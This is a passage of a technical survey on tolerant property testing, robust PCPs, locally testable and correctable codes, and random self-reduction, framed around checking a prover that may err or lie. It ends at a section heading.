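A natural standard tester for connectivity picks random vertices, explores around each, and rejects if it finds a small component cut off from the rest. Such a component is sound evidence that the graph is not connected, but it gives little information about how far the graph is from being connected. Suppose an honest prover describes a connected graph with D = 2 and mistakenly leaves out enough edges to isolate 1% of the vertices. The distance is only about 0.5%, yet a tester that samples 200 vertices finds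 an isolated one 87% of the time.

Ron describes an algorithm by Marko and Ron that counts components instead. A graph with c components needs exactly c − 1 new edges to become connected, so its distance is (c − 1)/M. To find c, give each vertex the weight 1/s, where s is the size of its component. The weights within any component add up to 1, so the weights of all vertices add up to c. The average weight can therefore be estimated from a sample:

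1. Pick 8/(δD)² random vertices.
2. Explore outwards from each until its whole component is known or the search has found more than r = 4/(δD) vertices.
3. Give a vertex the weight 1/s if its component has at most r vertices, and zero otherwise.
4. Multiply the average weight by n, subtract 1, and divide by M.

There are fewer than n/r = δM/4 large components, so ignoring them lowers the estimate by at most δ/4. By Chernoff's bound, the sampling error is at most δ/2 more than 96% of the time, and the estimate is then within δ of the true distance.

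With D = 2 and δ = 10%, the algorithm samples 200 vertices and stops each search soon after it reaches 20 vertices, whether the graph has a million vertices or a billion. An honest mistake has a limited effect, since leaving out one edge creates at most one new component and changes the distance by at most 1/M. Chazelle, Rubinfeld and Trevisan had earlier found a similar but more efficient algorithm that needs about 1/(δ²D) queries.

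### Dense graphs

In the dense graph model, any tester can be made to tolerate some errors. Goldreich and Trevisan showed that a tester with Q queries can be replaced by one that picks at most about 2Q random vertices and reads every pair among them. Each pair it reads is uniformly distributed, so by the union bound, its chance of reading an error is at most the number of pairs it reads times the fraction of pairs that are wrong. A tester that picks 20 vertices reads 190 pairs, so it tolerates errors in about one pair in 1,900, where that chance is at most about 10%, however large the graph is.

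The theorem of Fischer and Newman goes much further, since it gives an estimate of the distance to any accuracy. For example, a graph is bipartite if its vertices split into two groups with no edges inside either. The standard tester rejects if a sample of the vertices cannot be split this way. If 1% of the pairs in a dense bipartite graph are wrong, a sample of 50 vertices has about 12 wrong pairs out of 1,225, and one stray edge inside a group is usually enough to make the split impossible. A tolerant verifier instead looks for the split of the sample that leaves the fewest edges inside the groups, so the stray edges add only about 1% to the result.

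*Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited* (Gishboliner, Kushnir and Shapira, 2023) shows that a verifier can estimate how far a graph is from any hereditary property by picking enough random vertices and computing how far the graph on those vertices is from the property. A hereditary property is one that survives the removal of vertices, such as bipartiteness or the absence of triangles.

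The difficult question has been how many vertices are enough. Fischer and Newman divided the graph into a fixed number of parts, described it by the density of edges between them, and looked for the smallest change to those densities that would give a graph with the property. This method needed a huge number of parts, which led to the tower of exponentials in their query bound. Gishboliner and colleagues used a coarser division with far fewer parts. The hard part was showing that a small change in the densities corresponds to a small change in the graph, which they proved holds if the original division is slightly finer than the one they need at the end. For hereditary properties, this reduces the increase in queries to a single exponential.

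The number of queries can be enormous even when it doesn't depend on the size of the graph. For the absence of triangles, the best known bounds for the standard tester are already towers of exponentials, so the estimator is impractical even with only the polynomial increase that Carenini and Seth achieved. Their result also bounds only the number of queries, not the running time, which can be very long because the estimator searches through all labellings of its sample.

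### What the tolerant cases have in common

A verifier can tolerate mistakes with little extra work when it measures a quantity within a constant factor of the distance d. For the linearity test, the failure rate lies between d and 3d. For sorted lists, the share of big positions lies between d and roughly 2d. The component count and a large enough sample of a dense graph both give d itself, up to sampling error. In general, if the measured quantity lies between d and cd, a verifier can separate any two thresholds e1 and e2 with c × e1 below e2. The Reed–Solomon and binary-search tests have no such constant, because a single wrong entry can raise the failure rate from zero to one half.

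Sorted lists and connectivity show that intolerance to mistakes can come from the test rather than the property, since a better measurement restores tolerance. For some other properties, however, every tolerant tester must read far more of the input than a standard one.

The constant c also affects how many lies a prover can hide. To accept an honest prover with errors in 1% of a million entries, a verifier using the linearity test must set its upper threshold above 3%. A prover that makes no mistakes can then alter 30,000 entries before the guarantee of likely rejection applies. With a factor of 2 the number is 20,000, and with an exact estimate it approaches 10,000, though this takes more queries.

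## Robust soundness and error-tolerant codes

In the Reed–Solomon test with 128 sampled values, one wrong value makes the check fail. The verifier cannot fix this by accepting whenever changing a few values would make the check pass, because any 127 values fit some valid polynomial, so even random values are only one change away from passing. Such leniency works only if many values would have to change for an invalid object to pass its checks, which robust soundness guarantees.

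### Robustness and proof composition

*Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2004) defines robust soundness for PCPs. A verifier has robustness ρ and soundness error s if, for every false claim and every purported proof, the symbols it reads lie within distance ρ of a pattern it would accept with probability less than s. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary soundness. Expected robustness instead requires the average distance from an accepted pattern to exceed ρ.

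If a check on q symbols fails, at least one of those symbols must change for it to pass, so every sound verifier has robustness just below 1/q. Robust soundness therefore adds nothing to ordinary soundness when the verifier reads three bits, but it adds a good deal when the verifier reads thousands.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues wanted robustness in order to combine two proof systems. Suppose an outer verifier reads 10,000 bits of a proof to decide whether to accept. An inner verifier could check those bits by reading only 30, some from the 10,000 and some from an extra proof that the outer verifier would accept them. The inner system is a PCP of proximity, whose verifier reads only a few places of its input and so can reliably reject only inputs that are far from acceptable. It could miss an input that is one bit away. The combination is sound if the outer verifier's robustness is at least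 as large as the distance the inner verifier can detect. If a false claim leaves the outer verifier's bits far from acceptable at least half the time, and the inner verifier rejects such bits at least half the time, the combined verifier rejects the claim at least a quarter of the time while reading only 30 bits.

Dinur and Reingold (2006), in *Assignment Testers*, arrived at much the same idea independently. They describe how carelessly combining outer and inner verifiers can fail. When a claim is false, no single proof satisfies all the outer checks, but each check may be satisfiable on its own. If every inner proof comes with its own copy of the relevant bits, a prover can give the same bit different values in different copies and pass every check. An assignment tester prevents this by making all the inner verifiers read the same copy.

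Dinur and Reingold can also make any such tester robust by replacing each symbol of the proof with its encoding in an error-correcting code. To turn a rejected set of symbols into an accepted one, a prover must change at least one symbol into another, which takes many bit changes. If the tester reads three symbols, and the code makes each symbol five times longer and ensures that any two codewords differ in at least a fifth of their positions, the robustness is 1/30.

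### Accepting checks that nearly pass

Both papers assume that an honest prover makes no mistakes, but the definition of robust soundness already allows for some. A verifier with robustness ρ can accept every set of symbols within distance ρ of passing, and its probability of accepting a false claim is still less than s.

An honest prover benefits if the verifier's reads cover the proof evenly, meaning that every check reads the same number of symbols and every position is equally likely to be read. The symbols read in one check are called a view. If a fraction h of the proof is wrong, then on average a fraction h of each view is wrong. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction h/ρ of the views have more than a fraction ρ of their symbols wrong. With h at 1% and ρ at 10%, the honest prover fails at most 10% of the checks. If s is 1/2, a false claim fails at least half of them. A verifier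 that runs 42 checks and accepts if at most 11 fail will err less than 1% of the time in either case.

This allowance does not let a lying prover get a false claim accepted, because robust soundness covers every purported proof, however many lies it contains. But when the verifier must also judge a long input from a few reads, it can miss false entries in that input.

In *Tolerant Locally Testable Codes*, Guruswami and Rudra apply the same leniency to codes. The defect of a view is the fraction of its symbols that must change for the check to pass. They call a test c-robust if it always accepts codewords and every string's distance from the code is at most c times the average defect of its views. Their tolerant version of the test accepts a view when its defect is at most a threshold τ.

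The test still usually rejects strings that are far from the code. Suppose a string's distance from the code exceeds c(τ + 2)/3, so its average defect exceeds (τ + 2)/3. If a fraction p of the views have defect at most τ, the average defect is at most pτ + (1 − p), because no defect exceeds 1. These two bounds give p(1 − τ) < (1 − τ)/3, so the test accepts less than a third of the time.

The test usually accepts strings close to the code if its views fall into groups that each cover every position exactly once, as the rows of a table do. The nearest codeword passes every check, so a view's defect is at most the fraction of its symbols that differ from that codeword. The average of this fraction over a group of equal-sized views equals the string's distance d from the code. At most a fraction d/τ of the views therefore have a defect above τ, so the test accepts at least two thirds of the time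 when d ≤ τ/3.

The bound c(τ + 2)/3 in the first half is useful only if c is below 1.5, since no string can be at a distance above 1, and the tests that Guruswami and Rudra study have much larger proven constants. Averaging the defects of many views avoids this limit. The average lies between d/c and d, so a verifier that estimates it can separate any thresholds with c × e1 below e2. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use a similar method to strengthen soundness. If the average defect for a false claim exceeds ρ, they combine 2/ρ random checks into one, and at least half the time the symbols it reads are more than ρ/2 from acceptable.

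### Rows and columns of a table

In a product code, for example, each codeword is a square table whose rows and columns are all codewords of a smaller code. If each codeword of the smaller code lists the values of a polynomial of degree at most 12 at the same 100 points, with arithmetic modulo 101, the table has 10,000 entries. Two different polynomials agree at no more than 12 of the points, so two different codewords of the smaller code differ in at least 88 entries.

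Suppose an honest prover gets 100 entries wrong in a 100-by-100 grid. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a given row has none only about 37% of the time, so a verifier that tolerates no errors usually rejects after one check. A more lenient verifier picks a random row or column, finds the polynomial that fits it best, and accepts if at most five entries disagree. A row can fail this test only if it contains at least six mistakes, and 100 mistakes can produce at most 16 such rows. The same holds for columns, so the honest prover passes at least 84% of the time, wherever the mistakes fall.

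Finding the best polynomial is a decoding problem. For this code, a known algorithm solves it efficiently when up to about 65% of the entries are wrong, so an allowance of five is well within its limit.

Suppose a dishonest prover adds 1 to every entry in five of the rows. Each altered row still fits a polynomial perfectly, and each column has five wrong entries. The lenient verifier accepts every time, even though 500 entries are wrong.

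Adding up the disagreements works better. If the verifier reads ten rows and ten columns, the altered table gives a total of exactly 50. The honest table gives 20 on average, and when its mistakes are scattered at random, the total exceeds 35 less than one time in a thousand. The verifier can therefore separate the two by reading 1,900 entries and rejecting when the total exceeds 35. If all 100 honest mistakes are in one row, the verifier reads that row one time in ten, so it still accepts at least 90% of the time.

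The five altered rows are only one way to corrupt a table. For any table with 500 wrong entries, compared with its nearest codeword, a direct count gives a bound:

1. In a row with at most 44 wrong entries, the correct polynomial is still a best fit, because any other polynomial differs from it in at least 88 places. All the wrong entries in that row therefore count as disagreements. The same is true of columns.
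2. A wrong entry can go uncounted in both directions only if its row and its column each have at least 45 wrong entries.
3. There are at most 11 such rows and 11 such columns, so at most 121 wrong entries go uncounted.
4. The other 379 each add at least one disagreement, so the average over all 200 rows and columns is at least 1.9. For the honest table it is at most 1.

The same count works for up to about 1,500 wrong entries. Beyond that, Guruswami and Rudra rely on a theorem of Polishchuk and Spielman, which shows that the row-and-column test is c-robust with c at most 256. The true constant may be much smaller, but with only this bound, the thresholds must differ by a factor of more than 256, so an honest error rate of 0.4% is already too high.

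### Random lines

Polynomials in several variables have a test with a far better constant. A Reed–Muller codeword lists the values of such a polynomial, of total degree at most k, at every point of a space over a finite field. Along any line, these values are given by a one-variable polynomial of degree at most k. The verifier picks a random line, finds the one-variable polynomial of degree at most k that best fits the values on it, and measures the fraction of points on the line where the values differ from that polynomial.

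Friedl and Sudan proved that if the field is large enough compared with k and this fraction averages at most 1/9, the table's distance from the code is at most twice the average. The average is never more than the distance, because lines cover the space evenly. Under these conditions, measuring the average therefore gives the distance to within a factor of 2.

A table with 1% errors has an average defect of at most 1%, and one with 5% errors has an average defect of at least 2.5%. Chernoff's bound applies to averages of quantities between 0 and 1, so about 3,600 random lines are enough to tell the two tables apart with a 1% chance of error in each case, however the errors are arranged. In a four-dimensional space over a field of 101 elements, this takes about 364,000 reads from a table of 104 million entries. A strict test on the same table would fail on about 64% of the lines if the honest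 prover's 1% of errors were scattered at random.

Products of more than two copies of a code need fewer reads relative to their length. Guruswami and Rudra build on a robust test by Ben-Sasson and Sudan, which works for any starting code with large enough distance. For any γ above zero, they obtain codes of constant rate (the ratio of message length to codeword length) whose tolerant tester reads about n^γ of the n symbols. But the proven robustness constant is at least 2³², so thresholds based on it would allow less than one honest mistake per four billion symbols, even with averaging.

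### Evening out the queries

These codes have tests that already read every position equally often. PCP verifiers often do not. For them, Guruswami and Rudra use the method of storing extra copies, which works in three steps:

1. For each real query, add a dummy query to a uniformly random position, and shuffle them all. Each query now reaches position i with some probability cᵢ, which is at least 1/(2n).
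2. Write 4ncᵢ copies of symbol i, rounded down.
3. Whenever the tester would read symbol i, read one of its copies at random.

The new string is three to four times as long as the old one. The tester makes twice as many queries, and each query reads any given position with at most twice the uniform probability.

Guruswami and Rudra use this in a code built from a PCP of proximity. Each codeword consists of many copies of an ordinary codeword, followed by a proof that the copied string is an ordinary codeword. In an earlier version by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, the proof took up a fraction 1/log k of the string, where k is the message length. An honest prover could garble the whole proof and the string would still be very close to a valid one, but the verifier might reject it. Guruswami and Rudra repeat the smoothed proof until it fills a fixed fraction β of the string. The verifier runs the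 proximity test on a random copy of the codeword and a random copy of the proof, and also compares random symbols across copies of the codeword.

The resulting code has codewords of length k × exp((log k)^δ), slightly more than proportional to k, and its tester makes on the order of 1/δ queries. The tester rejects strings at distances of order δ and accepts those at distances up to order δ². If δ is 5% and the proximity verifier makes only 20 queries, which is a generous assumption, the paper's formula gives an acceptance threshold of only about one error in 19,000 symbols.

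Repetition changes the distance between strings, because a symbol with a thousand copies counts a thousand times as much as a symbol with one. This is why the method failed in the counterexample from the previous section, where copies of two symbols filled about half of the new string. In the code built from a PCP of proximity, the proof accounts for at most β of any string's distance. If the whole string is δ from valid, the copies of the codeword must contribute at least δ − β, and the verifier can detect errors there. Guruswami and Rudra conclude that there seems to be no general way to turn a standard tester into a tolerant one.

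### When some entries count for more

A verifier may weight some entries more heavily than others. In *Some recent results on local testing of sparse linear codes*, Kopparty and Saraf (2010) studied this for the Hadamard code. They measure a table's distance from the code as the probability that it differs from the nearest codeword at a position drawn from a distribution μ, which need not be uniform. They want a tester whose rejection probability is within constant factors of this weighted distance.

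The usual three-entry test may fail here because x + y can be a position that μ rarely or never selects. An honest prover could make many mistakes at such positions while the weighted distance stays near zero. Each query must therefore follow μ, at least approximately, and the queries must also satisfy a linear relation that the verifier can check.

Kopparty and Saraf show that this is possible if one can draw k positions, each distributed according to μ, whose sum is almost uniform over all positions. The verifier can then compute a corrected value at a position x by drawing k such positions that sum to x and adding their entries. It runs the usual linearity test on the corrected values and separately checks that they agree with the original table. The whole test makes 4k queries, each distributed almost exactly according to μ, so by the union bound the rejection probability is at most about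 4k times the weighted distance.

For example, suppose the positions in a table for a 20-bit message are subsets of its bits, and a subset drawn from μ includes each bit independently with probability 10%. Entries for small subsets then have the most weight. The sum of 30 independent draws is within about 1.2% of uniform, so if that is close enough for the theorem, 120 queries suffice.

Kopparty and Saraf's approach also covers other linear codes, because any binary linear code consists of selected positions of a Hadamard table. If μ is uniform on those positions, tolerance prevents the tester from rejecting because of values anywhere else. For random codes with few codewords, a constant number of queries is enough to tell whether a string is at distance 40% or 45% from the code. But the codewords are very long, because the message length is only proportional to the logarithm of the codeword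 length.

### Codes with constant rate and few queries

Guruswami and Rudra's ultimate goal was a tolerant code with constant rate and a constant number of queries. At the time, nobody knew whether such a code existed even without tolerance. That question was still open when Kopparty and Saraf surveyed the field in *Local Testing and Decoding of High-Rate Error-Correcting Codes* (2017). The best known constant-rate codes then needed about (log n)^(log log n) queries, up to a constant in the exponent.

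*Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (Dinur, Evra and colleagues, 2021) proved that such codes exist. Panteleev and Kalachev found them independently. Earlier expander codes put one bit on each edge of a graph and one constraint on each vertex. A string can be far from every codeword of these codes and still violate only one constraint, so random checks almost never catch it. Dinur and colleagues instead put the bits on squares and require the bits on the squares sharing each edge to form a codeword of a small code. These constraints overlap so much that a violation in one place forces others nearby. To test a string, the verifier picks a random vertex, reads the bits on all the squares that touch it, and checks that they form a codeword of a small product code.

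*Good Locally Testable Codes* (Dinur, Evra and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in standard testing, a codeword always passes and a string at distance d from the code fails with probability at least κd, for some constant κ. Tolerance follows from the union bound. If every square has four distinct corners, it belongs to the views of exactly four vertices, so the verifier reads all squares equally often. The paper gives the exact condition on the graph for the corners to be distinct. With q bits in each view, a string at distance d then fails with probability at most qd. By counting failures over repeated tests, a verifier can distinguish strings within distance e1 of the code from strings at distance e2 or more whenever e1 is below (κ/q) × e2, however long the codeword is.

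These codes therefore reach the goal, at least when the honest error rate is small enough. The limit depends on κ and q, and the theorem gives no numerical value for either. If each view held 400 bits, randomly scattered errors in 1% of the bits would spoil about 98% of the views, so the failure rate would hardly rise for a worse string. Measuring defects instead of counting failed views would keep the honest prover's average at 1%, but this helps only if far strings provably have larger defects. Without a stronger robustness theorem, we know only that each failed view has a defect of at least 1/q, which gives the same ratio of thresholds as before.

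The upper threshold e2 should also stay below half the minimum distance between codewords, so that an accepted string is closer to one codeword than to any other and the verifier knows which message it encodes. Dinur and colleagues (in the 2022 version) show that testable codes exist with about the best combinations of rate and distance known for any binary code. At rate 1/2, for example, the minimum distance can be about 11% of the bits. The upper threshold should then be below 5.5%, and an honest prover's error rate must be below 5.5% × κ/q to pass reliably. The union bound behind that error rate requires a tester that reads the bits evenly, which the existence result does not guarantee.

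*c³-Locally Testable Codes from Lossless Expanders* (2022) constructs another family with constant rate, distance and number of queries, using graphs in which small sets of vertices have almost as many neighbours as possible. By the union bound, these codes are also tolerant if their tester reads no bit much more often than the others. The lower threshold again shrinks as the number of queries grows.

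## Correcting accepted answers so that isolated lies do not survive

A verifier may need only one or two values from a table, and those values can be false even if the table passes a tolerant test. Suppose a prover encodes twenty yes-or-no facts as a Hadamard table, which has 1,048,576 entries, and the verifier cares only about the seventh fact. If the prover falsifies just the entry that records this fact, less than a millionth of the table is wrong. The chance that this entry causes any failure in 4,100 linearity checks is only about 1%, and a tolerant verifier would not reject after a single failure.

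A tolerant test limits only average-case error. Even if a randomly chosen entry is false with probability at most 5%, for example, the prover can still lie in an entry it picked because that entry matters. Local correction addresses this worst case by recovering the value of a chosen entry from a few other entries picked at random.

### Linear functions

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed the method for computer programs that may be faulty. As Warmbrand explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), the user tests the program, then corrects its output if it passes, and can make both steps as reliable as desired. A prover's table can take the place of the program.

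A linear function f satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so the verifier can find f(x) by picking a random r, reading the entries at x + r and r, and subtracting. It repeats this with fresh random choices and takes the majority result. In the Hadamard table, each position is a set of message bits, and x + r contains the bits that are in exactly one of x and r. To recover bit 7, the verifier might draw r = {2, 5, 7}, which makes x + r = {2, 5}. The two entries record the sums modulo 2 of the bits in these sets, so their difference is bit 7.

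Because r is uniformly random, so is x + r. If 5% of the table is false, each of the two entries read in an attempt has a 5% chance of being false, so by the union bound the attempt is right with probability at least 90%. Taking the majority of 25 attempts requires 50 reads and gives a wrong answer only if at least 13 attempts are wrong, which happens with probability less than one in a million.

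The prover gains little by aiming its lies at one value. For a fixed x, the positions form 524,288 pairs of the form r and x + r, and an attempt goes wrong only if exactly one entry in its pair is false. To make half the attempts for x go wrong, the prover must falsify 262,144 entries, a quarter of the table. An upper threshold of 5% allows only about 52,400 false entries. These can stay in the table, but they hardly ever affect a value the verifier uses.

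Correction also protects an honest prover. Suppose 1% of its entries are wrong, and the verifier requires the values at sixty random positions to match values it already knows. The prover passes about 55% of the time if the verifier reads the entries directly, and more than 99% of the time if the verifier corrects each value with five attempts.

The number of attempts needed rises with the fraction of false entries in the table. By Chernoff's bound, 62 attempts are enough to reduce the chance of error to one in a million when 10% of the entries are false, and about 680 are enough when 20% are. At 25%, an attempt may be right only half the time, so repetition no longer helps.

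### Low-degree polynomials

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the approach beyond linear functions. Kopparty and Saraf describe a version for Reed–Muller codes. To find the value at a point a, the verifier picks a random line through a, finds the one-variable polynomial that best fits the entries on that line, and evaluates the polynomial at a.

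For a polynomial of degree at most 12 in four variables over a field of 101 elements, the table has 104 million entries, and each line through the point a contains 100 other points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 12 on a line differ on at least 88 of those points, so the true polynomial is the best fit whenever at most 43 of the 100 entries are false. If 5% of the table is false, a random line has about five false entries on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 5/44 of the lines, or about 11%, have 44 or more false entries. A majority vote over 25 random lines, which takes 2,500 reads, therefore fails less than once in a million times.

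Thirteen entries are enough to recover the polynomial on a line, but only if all thirteen are correct. If 5% of entries are wrong, the union bound implies that recovery could fail on up to 65% of lines, which is too many for a majority vote. Reading the whole line requires more queries, but the polynomial can still be recovered when some entries are wrong.

The table is also very long for a polynomial with only 1,820 coefficients. Kopparty and Saraf note that Reed–Muller codes with two or more variables have a rate below 1/2. Multiplicity codes achieve a higher rate by recording the polynomial's partial derivatives at each point as well as its value. This allows polynomials of twice the degree at the same minimum distance, and with two variables the rate can approach 2/3. One line through a gives the value at a and the slope in that line's direction, so the verifier needs a second line to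 recover both partial derivatives.

Correction can require more reads than testing. Constant-rate codes can have testers that read a constant number of symbols, but Kopparty and Saraf report that correcting a symbol in any constant-rate code takes at least on the order of log n reads. The best codes in their 2017 survey need 2 to the power √(log n × log log n) reads, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

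### Only one codeword within reach

Correction recovers values of the nearest codeword, so the table must be closer to that codeword than half the minimum distance between codewords. If two codewords were both that close to the table, they would be closer to each other than the minimum distance allows. For the Hadamard code, the upper threshold must therefore be below 25%.

A table that differs from the true one in exactly 25% of its entries can be ambiguous. Suppose the prover takes the true table and the table for the same message with bit 7 changed. Where the two disagree, it copies half the entries from each. The result is equally far from both, and each attempt to recover bit 7 is right exactly half the time. Even a verifier that read the whole table could not tell which of the two messages was the true one.

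A threshold below 25% excludes this table, but the nearest codeword may still encode a false message. If the prover consistently encodes the message with bit 7 changed, every attempt to recover that bit gives the same false value, and correction would replace any stray entries that gave the true one. Correction removes isolated lies, but detecting a consistent one requires outside information, such as known values at random positions.

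An honest prover can have the same problem. If it makes mistakes while writing out the table, the verifier can correct them. But if it gets one of the twenty facts wrong and then encodes all twenty perfectly, half the table is wrong and correction cannot help. The honest error rate must therefore be the fraction of table entries that differ from the true codeword, which can be large even when the prover gets few of the underlying facts wrong.

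### Fixing the table before asking

The calculations so far assume that the prover cannot change the table after the verifier draws r. If the prover answers queries as they arrive and sees both x + r and r, it can subtract them to find x, then falsify one of the two answers. It can do this in all 25 attempts, so the majority vote returns the lie.

A program without memory cannot do this if it receives each position separately, because each position on its own is uniformly random and reveals nothing about x. An AI system that answers every query in a fresh session, with nothing shared between sessions, would be limited in much the same way. A prover that remembers earlier queries must commit to its table in advance, which cryptography makes possible.

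### Random self-reduction

Some functions, such as linear functions and polynomials, have a random self-reduction. This means that a fast procedure can compute the function's value at any input from its values at one or more random inputs, each drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the original input. A prover that is right on nearly all random inputs can then help the verifier compute the function at every input.

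*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists several problems with worst-case to average-case reductions, including the discrete logarithm, the permanent and certain lattice problems. The discrete logarithm of h is the exponent s for which gˢ = h, where g is a fixed number whose powers run through all the nonzero values modulo a prime. To find s, the verifier multiplies h by gʳ for a random r, asks the prover for the logarithm of the product, and subtracts r. It can check the result by raising g to it and comparing with h, so even with a prover that is right on only 5% of random inputs, the verifier can find the logarithm in about twenty attempts on average.

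The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. It is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, so over a large enough field the verifier can correct wrong answers by using other answers along random lines of matrices. The permanent is also very hard to compute. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute it. A verifier can therefore sometimes correct answers that it could not compute itself.

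### The evidence against NP-complete problems

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short evidence that a verifier can check quickly. Its hardest members, the NP-complete problems, include deciding whether a graph is 3-colourable. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* proves that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level, no NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, meaning one that chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on NP, each containing the one before, and most theorists expect its levels to be distinct.

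The reason is that such a reduction would also provide short evidence for no answers. Suppose it makes one query per run, and the verifier knows in advance that half of the queries it generates have the answer yes. The verifier runs the reduction on x 10,000 times, and a prover who wants to show that the answer for x is no supplies evidence for every query whose answer is yes. The prover can't invent evidence for the others, so it can lie only by withholding evidence. The number of yes answers is almost certainly between 4,850 and 5,150. If the verifier insists on evidence for at least 4,850, the prover can withhold evidence for at most about 300, so at least 97% of the runs give the right answer for x. Theorists do not expect evidence like this to exist for no answers to NP-complete problems.

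Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, extended the result to self-correctors. A self-corrector turns any algorithm that is right on most inputs, under some efficiently samplable distribution, into one that is right on every input. Its queries no longer have to follow a fixed distribution, but a non-adaptive self-corrector for an NP-complete problem would still collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

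Both theorems still stood in October 2026, according to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They are conditional, and neither rules out a reduction that makes many queries and chooses each one based on earlier answers. A proof that P = NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy and make both theorems vacuous, but a polynomial-time algorithm could then solve these problems without a prover. In early December 2026, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described P versus NP as open.

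Some approaches get around the barrier by using more than an algorithm's answers. Goldberg and colleagues describe a result by Hirahara that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every one has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2 to the power O(n/log n). This is much slower than polynomial time, and they prove that reaching polynomial time will require techniques that do not carry over to every hypothetical world with extra computing power. Ilango and Lombardi propose a general way to reduce the worst case to the average case using program obfuscation, which hides how a program works while preserving what it computes. Their approach requires stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

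The barrier matters mainly when the prover answers "no". A prover that says a graph is 3-colourable can show the colouring, but one that says no colouring exists has nothing comparable to show. The verifier could instead ask for the number of colourings, since such counting problems can be rewritten as permanents, whose values can be corrected. Feigenbaum and Fortnow likewise show that complete problems for PP, a class closely tied to counting, have random self-reductions. But the honest prover must then solve counting problems, which are probably much harder than the original question.

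### Answers in ordinary language

Nobody knows a random self-reduction for a question such as whether a ministry approved a particular bridge in 1987. Rephrasing the question 25 times does not provide one, because every version still reveals which fact it concerns, so a prover can lie about the bridge every time. Asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer does not provide one either. It removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not lies or stable misconceptions.

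The unique-codeword condition makes a plain list of claims hard to correct. If 10,000 claims are logically independent, changing any one of them gives another list that is just as consistent. The minimum distance is therefore one entry, and half of that is less than one entry, so the verifier cannot use the other claims to correct even one error. Asking the prover to encode its list redundantly would not help, since it can encode the lies too.

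An upper threshold of 5% can let through nearly 500 false claims. If the conclusion depends on twenty claims, all twenty may be among them. A safety argument that relies only on a low average error rate has the same weakness. If the verifier can tell which twenty claims matter, it should look up all of them, which takes far less work than the 1,750 random checks needed to test the whole list.

When an answer depends on both facts and computation, the verifier can treat the two separately. For example, if a prover reports a statistic calculated from a million hospital records, the prover can put the calculation into an algebraic proof format, and the verifier can correct the values it reads. Someone still has to check the records against the hospitals' files.

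## Proofs that tolerance can cost nearly as much as reading everything

Some properties have a standard tester that reads a constant number of entries, but every tolerant tester must read far more. In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow (2004) proved this for bit strings. They begin with a simpler example about inverse functions.

Suppose a prover wants to show that a table f with a million entries, each a number from 1 to a million, never repeats a value. It submits 999,999 copies of f and one table g, which should be the inverse of f. The verifier compares random entries across the copies to check that they agree. It then picks a random position i, reads f(i), looks up that value in g, and checks that the result is i. If f takes each of its values twice, g can lead back to only one of the two positions. At least half the checks then fail, so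 the chance that ten checks all pass is less than one in a thousand.

Suppose an honest prover has a valid f but garbles all of g. Only one entry in a million is wrong, so a tolerant tester must accept. It therefore has to judge f without relying on g, and the only sign that f is invalid is a repeated value. If every value occurs twice, the tester needs about 1,200 random reads for an even chance of finding a repetition, and this number grows with the square root of the table's length.

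### A hard property with a proof attached

The entries in that example are large numbers, and Fischer and Fortnow wanted the same effect with single-bit entries. In their first construction, the prover writes many copies of a message's Hadamard table, followed by one "long code". The long code lists the value of every yes-or-no function of the message, which takes 256 bits for a three-bit message. One of these functions, u, is 1 when the message has a required feature, such as having ones in exactly half its positions, and 0 otherwise. The prover could falsify the entry for u, so the verifier uses local correction. It reads the entries for a random function f and for f + u, and checks that they differ.

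Without the long code, a tester cannot determine whether exactly half the message's bits are ones by making a constant number of reads from the Hadamard table. But the long code for an n-bit message takes up only about 1/2ⁿ of the string. For long messages, an honest prover could get the entire long code wrong and stay within any fixed tolerance, so no tolerant tester can work with a constant number of reads.

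To prove that tolerant testers need a power of n, Fischer and Fortnow replaced the long code with PCPs of proximity:

1. Choose a property U that is hard to test. They use strings that consist of two palindromes of even length, one after the other.
2. Write such a string many times over.
3. Add PCPs of proximity showing that the string has property U. Make enough copies in step 2 that these proofs take up a vanishing share of the whole.

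Property U is hard because the verifier doesn't know where the first palindrome ends. Two positions mirror each other for only one possible dividing point, and a string of a million bits has about 500,000 of them. A verifier that reads 100 bits can compare 4,950 pairs, so it tests at most 1% of the dividing points. It needs about 1,000 reads to get a pair for every dividing point. Alon and colleagues had proved that every tester for this property needs on the order of √n reads.

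The attached proofs make standard testing easy. The verifier compares random bits across the copies, then runs the proximity verifier on the first copy. The number of reads in each step depends only on the distance parameter e. If both steps pass reliably, the copies are close to a string with property U, and the proofs are too short to add much to the distance.

A tolerant tester cannot use the proofs in this way, because it can be turned into a tester for property U that makes no more reads. To test an ordinary string v, the new tester runs the tolerant one on an imaginary long string made of copies of v followed by zeros where the proofs should be. When the tolerant tester reads a bit from a copy, the new tester reads that bit of v, and when it reads a bit of a proof, the new tester supplies a zero. If v has property U, the imaginary string is nearly valid, because only the proofs are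 wrong, and the tolerant tester accepts. If v is at distance 1/3 or more from U, the imaginary string is at distance more than 1/4 from valid, and the tolerant tester rejects. Testing U takes at least on the order of √n reads, so the tolerant tester must make at least that many.

The proofs and copies make the string much longer than v, which weakens the bound. For example, if a circuit of n² gates can decide U, the whole string has n⁵ bits, and √n is only the tenth root of its length.

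### Raising the cost to nearly the whole string

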